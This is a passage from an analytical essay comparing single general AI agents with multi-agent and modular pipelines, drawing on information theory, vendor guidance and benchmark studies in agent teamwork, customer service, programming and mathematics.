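Suppose the 2025 annual report gives revenue of $473 million and adds that $31 million came from a business the company bought that June. The extractor returns the record (2024: 412, 2025: 473), which is correct but omits the purchase. Without the purchase, revenue would have been $442 million and growth (442 − 412) / 412, or 7.3%. A second company with the same two figures and no purchase would produce an identical record, so the writer model can't distinguish the two companies. If half of all companies with these figures had made a purchase, the passage would supply one bit of information about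 whether this company did, and the record would supply none. A single model that had read both passages could have mentioned the purchase.

The developer can add a third field to the record, or send the passage too so that the writer has everything the extractor had. But the developer has to anticipate which fields later questions will need, and longer messages take more time to read, since the two-number record is easy to check partly because it leaves so much out.

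The inequality limits the information available to a model but not how well the model uses it. Models often do worse when their context fills with irrelevant text, so a message that leaves out that text can improve the answer. The inequality also applies inside a monolithic model, where each layer works only from what the earlier layers computed. But training determines what those layers keep, while a person usually decides what goes into the record.

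### Errors that cannot travel back

The other mechanism concerns learning. Suppose users complain that "Revenue grew by 14.8%" is misleading because it hides the purchase, and the developer gives such answers a poor score. In a network trained end to end, the training algorithm can work out how an early weight θ contributed to the error L by multiplying three effects:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂y) × (∂y/∂z) × (∂z/∂θ)

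From right to left, these are the effect of the weight on the internal state z, the effect of z on the answer y, and the effect of y on the error. After enough complaints, the early layers may start passing information about purchases forward, though nobody specified that purchases matter.

The revenue pipeline breaks this chain at the record. The record consists of digits, and a tiny change to the extractor's weights normally leaves every digit unchanged, so the algorithm has no direction in which to adjust them. The extractor's own target doesn't help either, because the extractor already copies the two figures accurately. So every component can score perfectly while the system as a whole gives misleading answers.

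The developer has to notice the pattern, add a field for acquired revenue, collect examples and retrain the extractor. That is probably the quicker repair for one complaint, but end-to-end training has the advantage when there are ten thousand complaints with hundreds of different causes.

Developers can also reward the whole pipeline for good final answers and let it learn by trial and error. This works when components communicate in text, but it usually takes many more attempts. Any training on the final answer makes the record lose some of its meaning, because an extractor that is free to learn about purchases could also drift to the false record of 100 and 114.8.

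### One model that keeps the whole context

In the current version of Shah's view, one general model gets the whole task and all the context, but its searches, calculations and files stay outside the model as explicit steps. Anthropic's article *Building agents* (Diane Sarkis, October 2026) recommends this design to companies that build on Claude. It advises them to consider folding three kinds of component into the main agent's loop: planners, routers that classify requests and pass them on, and subagents that each cover one subject.

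The article describes how companies end up with multi-agent systems. Each team builds an agent for its own product, and a central team puts an orchestrator on top, so the architecture copies the organisation chart. Details get lost between agents. Hundreds of overlapping subagents accumulate with no clear owner, and each team tests only its own piece, so nobody measures how the whole system performs. One company found that a dozen specialist subagents made its customer service slower and its tone inconsistent. Another compared its multi-agent system with a single loop and found that the loop ran about twice as fast.

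In place of subagents, Anthropic suggests skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. The agent sees only a short description of each skill until then, and it can search for tools in the same way. Anthropic gives three reasons why this can work better:

1. An agent that has seen the result of every earlier step can connect them, which is harder to do from a series of summaries.
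2. Loading instructions on demand keeps the context from filling up, and a full context was the main reason teams had divided the work.
3. Since Claude Opus 4.5, models have been able to do much more than most teams expected.

The first reason is that, by the data processing inequality, an orchestrator can't recover information that its subagents' answers leave out. In the question about forty companies, four subagents might take ten each. If one company sold a division to another, the first company's fall in revenue and the second's growth are partly the same event. A subagent that reads only one of the two reports and returns a percentage can't make the connection, and neither can the orchestrator that receives the percentages.

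Anthropic's earlier guide *Building multi-agent systems* compares such handoffs to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person. In the company's tests, multi-agent designs typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) as single agents on equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a separate planner, programmer, tester and reviewer, the subagents used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work.

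Some tasks are hard to divide among narrow models. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) gives the example of a customer returning an item, who may need the shopping agent to look at the order history, the current cart and the catalogue together. If each subject has its own subagent, either every subagent needs access to everything or the conversation has to move from one subagent to another mid-task.

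Anthropic still uses subagents in its products, including its research system, and its guides describe several cases in which the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

| Work | Anthropic's advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists that wait for each other's results or use the same data | Fold into one loop | Every handoff loses detail and adds delay |
| Independent lines of research | Keep as subagents | They can run in parallel, in fresh contexts that the system then discards |
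| Testing a finished piece of work | Keep as a subagent | The checker needs the work and the criteria, not the history |
| Tasks that fill the context with material the rest of the job doesn't need | Keep as a subagent | Only a short result needs to come back |
| A regulated service, such as a pharmacy, that already has its own agent | Hand the conversation over | That agent has its own compliance rules |

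The subagents in the middle three rows return a short, well-defined result. Passing on only that result loses little that the receiver needs, and a person can read it. Following Anthropic's advice therefore removes the interfaces where messages worked worst and keeps many of those that would be most useful to a person reading the messages.

### How far to trust the advice

This is a vendor's account of its own customers. Anthropic names none of them in the article and publishes no scores for the comparisons behind its main claim. Shazal and Koen wrote in September that a single agent with skills had "consistently" beaten the alternatives on quality. The October article cites the same comparisons but uses "frequently" instead. The German trade site KIberblick noted in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) that the article also promotes Anthropic's migration kit.

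Anthropic's commercial interests are mixed, since it charges by the token and is recommending the design that usually uses fewer. I worry more about the choice of comparison, because the article suggests that many of the customers' old systems were poor. A company that modelled its architecture on its organisation chart may gain from any careful redesign, including a better multi-agent one.

Merging components can also remove steps that a reader relied on. KIberblick describes a customer support agent from Anthropic's article that became faster after the merger but stopped following one procedure. Asked about a delivery date, the main agent answered by itself, where the old system would have consulted the shipping specialist and left a record of doing so. The new log contains only the answer. Anthropic's remedy is to merge one subagent at a time, run each test several times and check which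 individual tasks have started to fail.

Much of the single agent's work stays visible. Shazal and Koen recommend making every element of the shopping screen a tool, so that the agent displays products by sending a structured request. The log then records exactly which products the customer saw, and in what order, but not why the model chose them over others.

### What companies run

Companies' systems seem to be divided into more parts than Anthropic's advice would suggest, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Rethinking Query Optimization for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kaoudi and Giurgiu, December 2025) analysed pipelines derived from 62 real deployments in areas such as customer support and financial analysis. The pipelines most often had five to seven tasks. About 43% of tasks involved a deterministic component, such as a database query, which always returns the same output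 for the same input. The most common structure, at 34%, was a simple chain like the revenue pipeline.

These percentages seem to describe 9,000 pipelines that the researchers built by varying the tasks found in the 62 deployments, so they partly reflect how the pipelines were built. Every pipeline also had at least three tasks, so the sample can show what composite systems look like, but not how common they are compared with single agents. The researchers attributed the popularity of chains to ease of development, not efficiency.

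Their experiment does show one economic reason to keep components separate. They tried 10,000 ways of assigning models and database engines to the parts of a ten-part customer support pipeline. The cost of a run ranged from $0.01 to $2.04, and estimated quality from 0.76 to 0.95. Among the assignments that no other beat on cost, speed and quality together, 96% used a mix of models. The best-quality one used an expensive model only where it made a real difference. A single general model can't save money this way unless it passes some of the work to cheaper ones. However, the experiment had no single-agent version for comparison, and its models were old by late 2026.

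The survey by Pan and colleagues is better evidence about practice because it asked developers about systems in use. Most of the interviewed teams had short, predefined workflows. About 93% of the surveyed systems served people rather than other software, and two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond. The interviewed teams said that agents this slow were still about ten times faster than the staff who had done the work before. Under those conditions, the delay that Gwern argues humans add matters little, and people often stayed on as the final check.

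The teams had used earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, while Anthropic's third reason concerns Opus 4.5 and later models. The survey therefore can't show whether companies would still choose fixed workflows now. Its participants also came largely from the researchers' professional networks.

Vendors' own surveys don't show whether businesses are using fixed pipelines or single agents running in a loop. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) describes a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, and Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that more than half of businesses were deploying agents with multi-step workflows, a category that could include both.

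Pan and colleagues concluded that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability" to keep their systems reliable. If so, the fact that short workflows are common is not evidence against Shah, who claimed only that integrated systems would perform better.

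## Whether dividing the work costs performance

When Shah and Ngo debated Drexler's AI services in 2019, both concluded that a lot depended on how well hard tasks split into parts, but neither had a way to test this. By 2025 language models could work as agents, and researchers began comparing the scores of single agents and teams of agents on the same tasks.

The comparison means little unless it controls for the resources each side uses. A team of five agents makes at least five calls to a model where one agent might make one, and a single agent would also do better with five tries. The more careful studies therefore run matched-budget comparisons, in which both designs may use the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens, turns or money.

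Almost all of these tests compare several copies of a general model with one copy. They measure how much performance is lost by dividing the work, but they are poor evidence about the value of narrow models. A team of five GPT-5 agents passes messages that a person can read, so its score is some evidence of how much readable interfaces reduce performance. But every agent on the team is as large and general as the single agent the team is compared with.

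### Errors in a chain

Suppose a task takes n steps, every step has to come out right, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing correctly is

P = pⁿ

With five steps at 95% each, P is 0.95⁵, or 77%. A system whose every part looks reliable fails almost one time in four.

Errors compound in the same way for a single agent that takes the same five steps, so compounding is not in itself an argument against dividing the work. Dividing the work provides a place to put a checker after each step. If the checker repairs four errors in five, the chance that a step goes wrong falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain succeeds 0.99⁵, or 95%, of the time. Real checkers also make mistakes. If the checker also spoils one correct result in a hundred, each step is right with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.9805, and the chain succeeds 91% of the time.

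The few lines of code that would have caught 437 in the revenue pipeline are a checker of this kind, and they take almost no compute to run. Where no program can recognise an error, another model has to do the checking, and it may use as much compute as the step it checks and have the same weaknesses.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes an extreme case of dividing the work. Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs one at a time, over a million steps without an error. To have even a 50% chance of that, a system must fail on fewer than about seven steps in ten million. The builders gave each move to fresh model calls that saw only what the move required, and kept sampling until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. This method suits the puzzle because its whole state fits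 in a short message. It doesn't suit an essay like Ngo's, where the writer's overall impression changes along the way.

### Long contexts and lossy handoffs

The formula treats p as fixed, but models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up with earlier work. Tran and Kiela use the data processing inequality to argue that a single agent with perfect use of its context uses information at least as efficiently as any team that passes summaries, given the same budget of thinking tokens. Anchan and Sen drop the assumption of perfect context use and ask when the benefit of a fresh context outweighs the information lost in the handoff.

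They let the chance that a step fails, ε, grow with the number of tokens c in the context. They then work with g = −ln(1 − ε), because these quantities add up along a chain where probabilities would multiply. Handing over to a fresh agent empties the context but adds a loss h for whatever the summary leaves out. In their illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, with

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c and h = 0.02

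The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps. A single agent that carries everything fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Adding up the losses gives the chance of a ledger without errors:

| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five |
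|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 5% | 16% |

Dividing a short ledger into single transactions lowers accuracy, because the nine handoffs reduce it more than the clean contexts improve it. On long ledgers, almost any division is better than none, and moderately sized pieces work best. If accuracy didn't fall as the context grew, dividing the work would only add handoff errors, and a single agent would do better at every length.

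Anchan and Sen chose those numbers to be plausible, but they also tested the idea. They measured how much one model's accuracy on a ledger task fell as the context grew and how much was lost in a handoff, then predicted that a chain of five-step agents would overtake a single agent at about ten steps. The chain did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they didn't observe the crossover, and they tested only one task and one model.

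The case for dividing sequential work therefore depends largely on models handling long contexts poorly. Developers can also address that problem without dividing the work, for example by loading skills only when an agent needs them.

An answer can lose accuracy each time one agent passes it to another. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) model this loss for yes-or-no answers in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. They define an answer's bias μ so that its accuracy is (1 + μ)/2, and assume that each message preserves a fraction γ of the bias. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a bias of 0.6. If γ is 0.9 and the answer passes through five messages, the bias falls to 0.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.35, and accuracy falls to 68%.

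In Liu and colleagues' analysis, one agent's bias grows roughly as its computing budget to the power β, while the bias of a hierarchy of agents grows as the number of agents to the power s. Until the gains level off, the hierarchy beats a single agent with the same total budget exactly when s is greater than β. Lossy messages lower s, and so do shared errors, which are likely when the agents are copies of one model. Liu and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations that follow their own assumptions, and cited experiments by Kim and colleagues for real agents.

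### One budget, six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran 260 configurations of models and designs on six benchmarks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In decentralised teams, the agents debated. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, and hybrid teams added direct messages between agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

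Every design had the same prompts and tools, and the researchers capped the total number of rounds, so a team had to share the rounds that a single agent could use alone. In practice the matching was loose, because the average single agent took about 7 turns and the average centralised team about 28, which if anything favoured the teams.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
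|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The best team on financial analysis raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of about 81%. Across all the tasks and team designs, the average relative change was −0.3%.

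The transcripts help explain the results at the two ends of the table. To analyse a merger, one agent can read regulatory news, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess the effects on operations, all without waiting for each other's results. An orchestrator then combines what they return. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto a grid and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could see, and a third to do the crafting. Two of the three assignments were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up budget the agents needed for planning.

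Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and found that adding agents stopped helping once a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks. Beyond that point there is less room for improvement, but coordination takes as much effort as before. The model identified the best design 87% of the time on configurations held out from the fitting. The work was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

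With only six benchmarks, the effect of the threshold is hard to separate from that of the kind of task. Minecraft planning combined a fairly strong single agent with strictly sequential work, while financial analysis combined a weak one with work that splits easily. A single agent solved only 34% of the command-line tasks, yet the best team improved on that by less than 2%. The statistical term that produces the threshold was also no longer significant when the researchers allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which compares seven designs on ten benchmarks using GPT-4.1, likewise found gains on some tasks and losses on others.

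The study's measure of error amplification estimates, from the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with an orchestrator that checked the agents' work amplified them 4.4 times. But independent teams gave wrong answers only 1.2 times as often as single agents, failing on 63.0% of tasks against 53.4%. Central checking helped, since centralised teams almost matched single agents overall, with 46.3% success against 46.6%. Once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination, however, error amplification didn't reliably predict performance.

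Teams used more resources than a single agent even when their scores were equal. Kim and colleagues put the overhead at 58% for independent agents, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrids. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team. The number of turns also rose faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve implies about 157 turns for a team of ten.

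### What one agent can do with the same money

A single agent can also use a larger budget, by thinking for longer or by answering several times and taking a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, November 2026) audits nine studies and 516 multi-agent configurations to check whether published gains survive comparison with a single agent used this way.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. It compared three ways of using a model, with accuracy averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks:

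| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent answers once | 0.670 |
| Five agents answer separately and vote | 0.747 |
| The same five agents then debate | 0.715 |

Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer, but about three points lower than a vote among the answers that the five debaters gave before reading each other's messages. The discussion therefore added computation and lowered accuracy.

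A simple model shows how discussion can do harm. Let p be the agents' accuracy before a round of debate. Suppose the round turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability a, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability b. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the turning point is 75%. Agents that start at 80% gain 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and lose 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the round costs them two points, although each wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as each right one. This is one way in which debate can help weak agents and hurt strong ones.

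In studies that compared teams with both a single answer and several sampled answers from one agent, teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the agent could sample several answers. Against baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average and failed to beat the baseline in 74% of comparisons. Against matched-budget baselines alone, the gap was 1.2 points, but that figure comes from two studies, one of them by Kim and colleagues.

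Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Debate among five copies got 56.7% of the questions right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens, a difference in accuracy within the margin of error. The debaters were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of the questions, against 2.4% for five independent answers, so a reader who took agreement as a sign of correctness would have been misled more often by the debates.

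The audit doesn't establish how often teams lose in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the nine studies by hand, and six of them were sceptical audits. A single study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The one study that traced accuracy across a range of budgets found a small gain of 0.020 for teams, though it didn't match the two sides question by question. Results from an experiment on a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B may not hold for frontier models.

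### Where extra agents could help

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests further testing of three conditions under which communication between agents could bring a real gain: the agents hold different information, an outside verifier filters their changes, or the agents run on models that make different errors.

If every agent reads the same material, messages between them can't add information about the answer. They can only prompt more computation, which a single agent could also do. Splitting the information among the agents makes a gain possible, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a test in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the criteria that favoured a decoy, but each saw only two of the six criteria that favoured the right candidate.

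Agents that debated got 18.2% of questions right, and agents that voted without discussion got 7.7%, while random guessing would get 25%. One agent that saw all the criteria got 92.5% right, using 777 tokens instead of the debate's 23,604. Only 6% of debates had every debater mention all of its private clues. Replacing the debaters' messages with ones from unrelated questions raised the score to 24.8%, probably because irrelevant messages didn't pull the agents towards the decoy answer.

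This matters for one of Drexler's safety controls, limiting what each component knows. An artificial test with a small model shows that the parts may fail to combine information even when they are free to share it, but it doesn't measure how much performance a good system would lose under that control. When all the evidence fits in one context and nobody needs to keep it apart, splitting it is a poor way to improve performance.

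A fair comparison gives the single agent and the divided system the same outside verifier, such as a compiler or a set of tests. On a Python programming task with tests and information split between agents, debate scored 8.7 points higher than a version with irrelevant messages, but the uncertainty range was −1.3 to +18.8 points.

Models from different developers might make different mistakes and so catch each other's, as Drexler expected when he called for diverse checkers. Pairing Llama with Qwen made the errors less alike, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.003. In a preliminary test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made entirely of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated gained 2 points. None of these experiments tested a specialist trained for one step of the task, where the differences could be much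 larger.

### Gains and their baselines

Several widely cited results favour dividing the work. In the best known, from June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answers by splitting the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

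The team used more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic estimated that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many. If those averages held in the test, the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* also attributes many of the improvements from multi-agent systems to their greater use of tokens.

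The 90.2% gain reflects both the extra tokens and the division of work, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. The gain is still useful, because a single agent can't always make good use of four times as many tokens. Its context fills up and its searches run one at a time. Dividing the work is a practical way to use more tokens on a question about hundreds of people at dozens of companies.

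A result from August 2026 looks stronger at first. *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the e-commerce company Rakuten built to answer questions about business data. Five agents work in sequence, one each for retrieving data, analysing it, writing the report, suggesting follow-up questions and configuring charts. The pipeline passed 95.3% of 300 tests, compared with 72.7% for a single agent on the same model, GPT-4.1.

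The single agent had one prompt for all five jobs and used about 10,200 tokens ($0.03) per question, against 30,800 ($0.08) for the pipeline. For the pipeline's $0.08, it could have tried each question more than twice, but nobody tested what it would have scored. It also lacked the filter that screens the pipeline's inputs, and 40 of the 300 tests were attacks that the system had to block. The pipeline blocked all 40 and the single agent blocked 21. Leaving those tests out narrows the gap, but the pipeline still scores 94.6% against the single agent's 75.8%, so the missing filter isn't the main explanation.

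The developers also removed agents one or two at a time. Without the analysis agent, answer quality dropped from 4.52 to 3.38 out of 5, but the pass rate stayed at 95.3% in every version. They never removed the agent that turns questions into database queries. So the gain in accuracy probably comes from giving that job its own instructions, and a single agent that loaded the same instructions when needed might have achieved much of the same gain.

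In a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which both Anchan and Sen and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi discuss, GPT-5's score on a task that needs a lot of context rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when an expert designed how to divide the work. Automatically designed teams mostly did worse than one model that answered several times and voted, and the teams often cost more than ten times as much. This suggests that a person who understands a task can divide it much better than current software can. However, the PACE audit lists the jump to 96.5 among gains where the two systems being compared did not have matching access to outside tools.

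Dividing the work can also reduce token use. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) compares a single agent whose prompt contains every role and workflow with a team that activates only the prompts each request requires. The single agent used about four times as many input tokens. Models that reason at length before answering did slightly better as a single agent, while other models did slightly better, and more consistently, as a team. Here too, the extra token use came from how the developers had built the single agent, which read all the instructions on every call.

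### Newer models and working products

Most of these studies used models that were old by late 2026. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two newer ones in October, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Vals AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks, had each model build 50 web applications from written specifications, both alone and as the leader of a team with up to five subagents at once. Automated testers then clicked through each application. The test also varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

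| Model and effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Cost per app alone | Cost per app as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

The teams were free to spend more than the single agents, and they spent 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. Only GPT-6 Sol's gain at medium effort, 7.3 points, was statistically significant. Turning up the effort of a single Sol agent raised its score further, to 89.0%, but cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long. Most of the teams' extra spending went on rereading, because each subagent holds its own copy of the specification and its own working notes and sends them to the model again with every call.

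A team can also save time, which comparing tokens or money doesn't show. At maximum effort, the Sol team finished in 28 minutes and the single agent in 38, because the team's leader split the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes. The Opus leader usually wrote a shared contract first, setting out how the parts of the application would fit together, and then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. A person could inspect that contract before the agents build on it, but Opus 5.5's teams took 2.3 times as long as the single agent at maximum effort, and the extra time brought no measurable gain in score. Vals AI ran each setup only once, on one kind of work.

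Customer service is a harder case for teams, because information arrives late and only one agent can talk to the customer. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three on simulated airline, retail and telecom conversations. In the team, an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser interpreted company policy. They limited each team's output to four times what the single agent produced in a fairly long conversation.

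The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, which covered 12 of them, the team scored 28 points lower on average. The 45% rule predicted a gain in only two combinations, and the team scored 13 and 22 points lower in those. Removing the spending limit let the team match the single agent in one of the two, at 5.5 times the tokens. About a third of the team's conversations ran out of budget. Preventing wrongful changes to records might justify using a team, but the team made 43 in 1,950 conversations and the single agent made 55, a difference too small to show that the team prevents them. The team's only clear gain, of 10 points, came when Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer in one combination.

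The design of one interface may explain much of this. The orchestrator gave orders to the database agent without seeing the definitions of that agent's tools. Of the orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only a quarter exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial after the main experiment, Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions, and the share carried out exactly as written rose to 72%. They didn't repeat the full experiment with that change. The study is therefore good evidence against this particular team and weaker evidence against dividing customer service among agents. Yang and Shi could count the faulty orders because they are plainly visible in the log.

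Companies also have to choose how much an agent's tools should limit what it can do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, April 2026) compares three ways for a model to operate business software: calling ready-made tools from a catalogue, clicking through web pages as a person would, and writing and running its own commands in a terminal. The researchers, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested four models on 729 tasks.

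With Claude Opus 4.6, agents solved 39.2% of tasks with the tool catalogue at an average of $0.58 per task, 79.9% with the browser at $3.97, and 78.7% with the terminal at $1.22. Across the four models, agents solved 33% to 39% of tasks with the catalogue and 73% to 79% with the terminal. Every version used a single agent, so the comparison shows the effect of narrow tools, not of narrow models or teams. In one task, ordering an iPad, the agent with the catalogue found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed. The terminal agent made several command errors, corrected them and placed the order.

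Having more tools didn't solve the problem. ServiceNow's catalogue had 83 tools, and agents using it solved at most 18.5% of the tasks. The catalogue for ERPNext, a program for managing a company's stock and accounts, had seven, but they could create, read, change or delete any type of record. Agents using them solved between 56% and about 69% of the tasks. The researchers used publicly available catalogues without extending them, so a company that built its own might do better. It would still have to either foresee every operation its agents will need or offer a few tools general enough to cover them.

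## Specialised and general systems in four fields

Shah's main evidence for integrated systems was that end-to-end training had replaced modular designs in several fields. Programming, mathematics, protein design and driving are a more recent test, because composite and more general systems have attempted the same kind of task in each field. Some of the composite systems also contain narrow models, which were mostly absent from the studies of agent teams.

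### Programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the most direct comparison. OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, and later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model. Each problem has subtasks that earn points separately, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

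To build o1-ioi, OpenAI took its reasoning model o1, trained it further on programming problems and surrounded it with a selection procedure that engineers had designed for the contest:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write generators of random test inputs, along with small programs that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. Keep 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accept.
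3. Run every candidate program on these inputs, and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
4. Score the programs using a learned scoring function, their errors on the generated inputs and their failures on the public examples, then average the scores within each cluster.
5. Submit the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

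Every stage produced something a programmer could inspect. The system scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. If the rules had allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362 without selection, just above the gold medal threshold. The model had already written many of the programs it needed, but the procedure failed to pick them out.

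o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computation. No engineer had designed a testing method for o3. When an answer was hard to verify, though, it often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility, and compared the outputs of the two on small cases.

Ratings on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, help separate the effects of the different parts:

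| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, the further-trained model alone | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The complete o1-ioi scored 541 points higher than o1. Further training added 134 of those points, a simple filter that only runs the examples printed with each problem added 285, and clustering and ranking added 122. Switching to o3 added another 510 points.

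This fits the pattern in Sutton's essay, but OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1. It also didn't report a test of o3 with the older procedure, which might have raised o3's score as well. Sampling 1,024 programs and submitting 50 is also a selection procedure, though a much simpler one.

Engineers kept building elaborate procedures for weaker models. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia put a similar one around gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their system generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour, ranks the clusters and submits programs from them in turn. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reached a gold medal score on the 2025 contest, the first for an open-weight model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding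 Competitions* (2026) combines specialised training on contest problems with a loop that generates and refines programs, and tests the result on the 2025 and 2026 contests. A specialised procedure can therefore bring a weaker model up to a level that a stronger one reaches with much less help, which is useful to anyone who can't get the stronger model or doesn't want to pay for it.

Ordinary software work moved in the same direction. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview was not trained to run code or edit files, so the company tested it on 500 real software issues inside Agentless, a fixed pipeline that locates the faulty code, drafts repairs and checks them. By 2026 the leading coding products, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, ran a single agent that could use a terminal and a file editor to search, edit and test in any order. When these products use a team of agents,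 as in Vals AI's experiment, the lead agent also determines how to divide the work.

This change removed the fixed sequence of stages, but programmers still have much of what they need to check the work. An agent's edits are readable code, and its commands and test results stay in the log. A slow checking program of the kind o3 wrote is at least as easy to follow as o1-ioi's clusters. However, o1-ioi tested every candidate, while o3 wrote a checking program for only some problems. A developer who wants the check every time still has to put it in the code around the model.

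### Mathematics

In January 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past mathematical olympiads, while the best earlier program solved 10. AlphaGeometry paired a language model with an ordinary program that derived every consequence it could from the facts in the diagram. When the program got stuck, the language model proposed an extra point or line, and the program started deriving again. The proof was a list of elementary steps, and readers could identify the language model's contributions by the new points.

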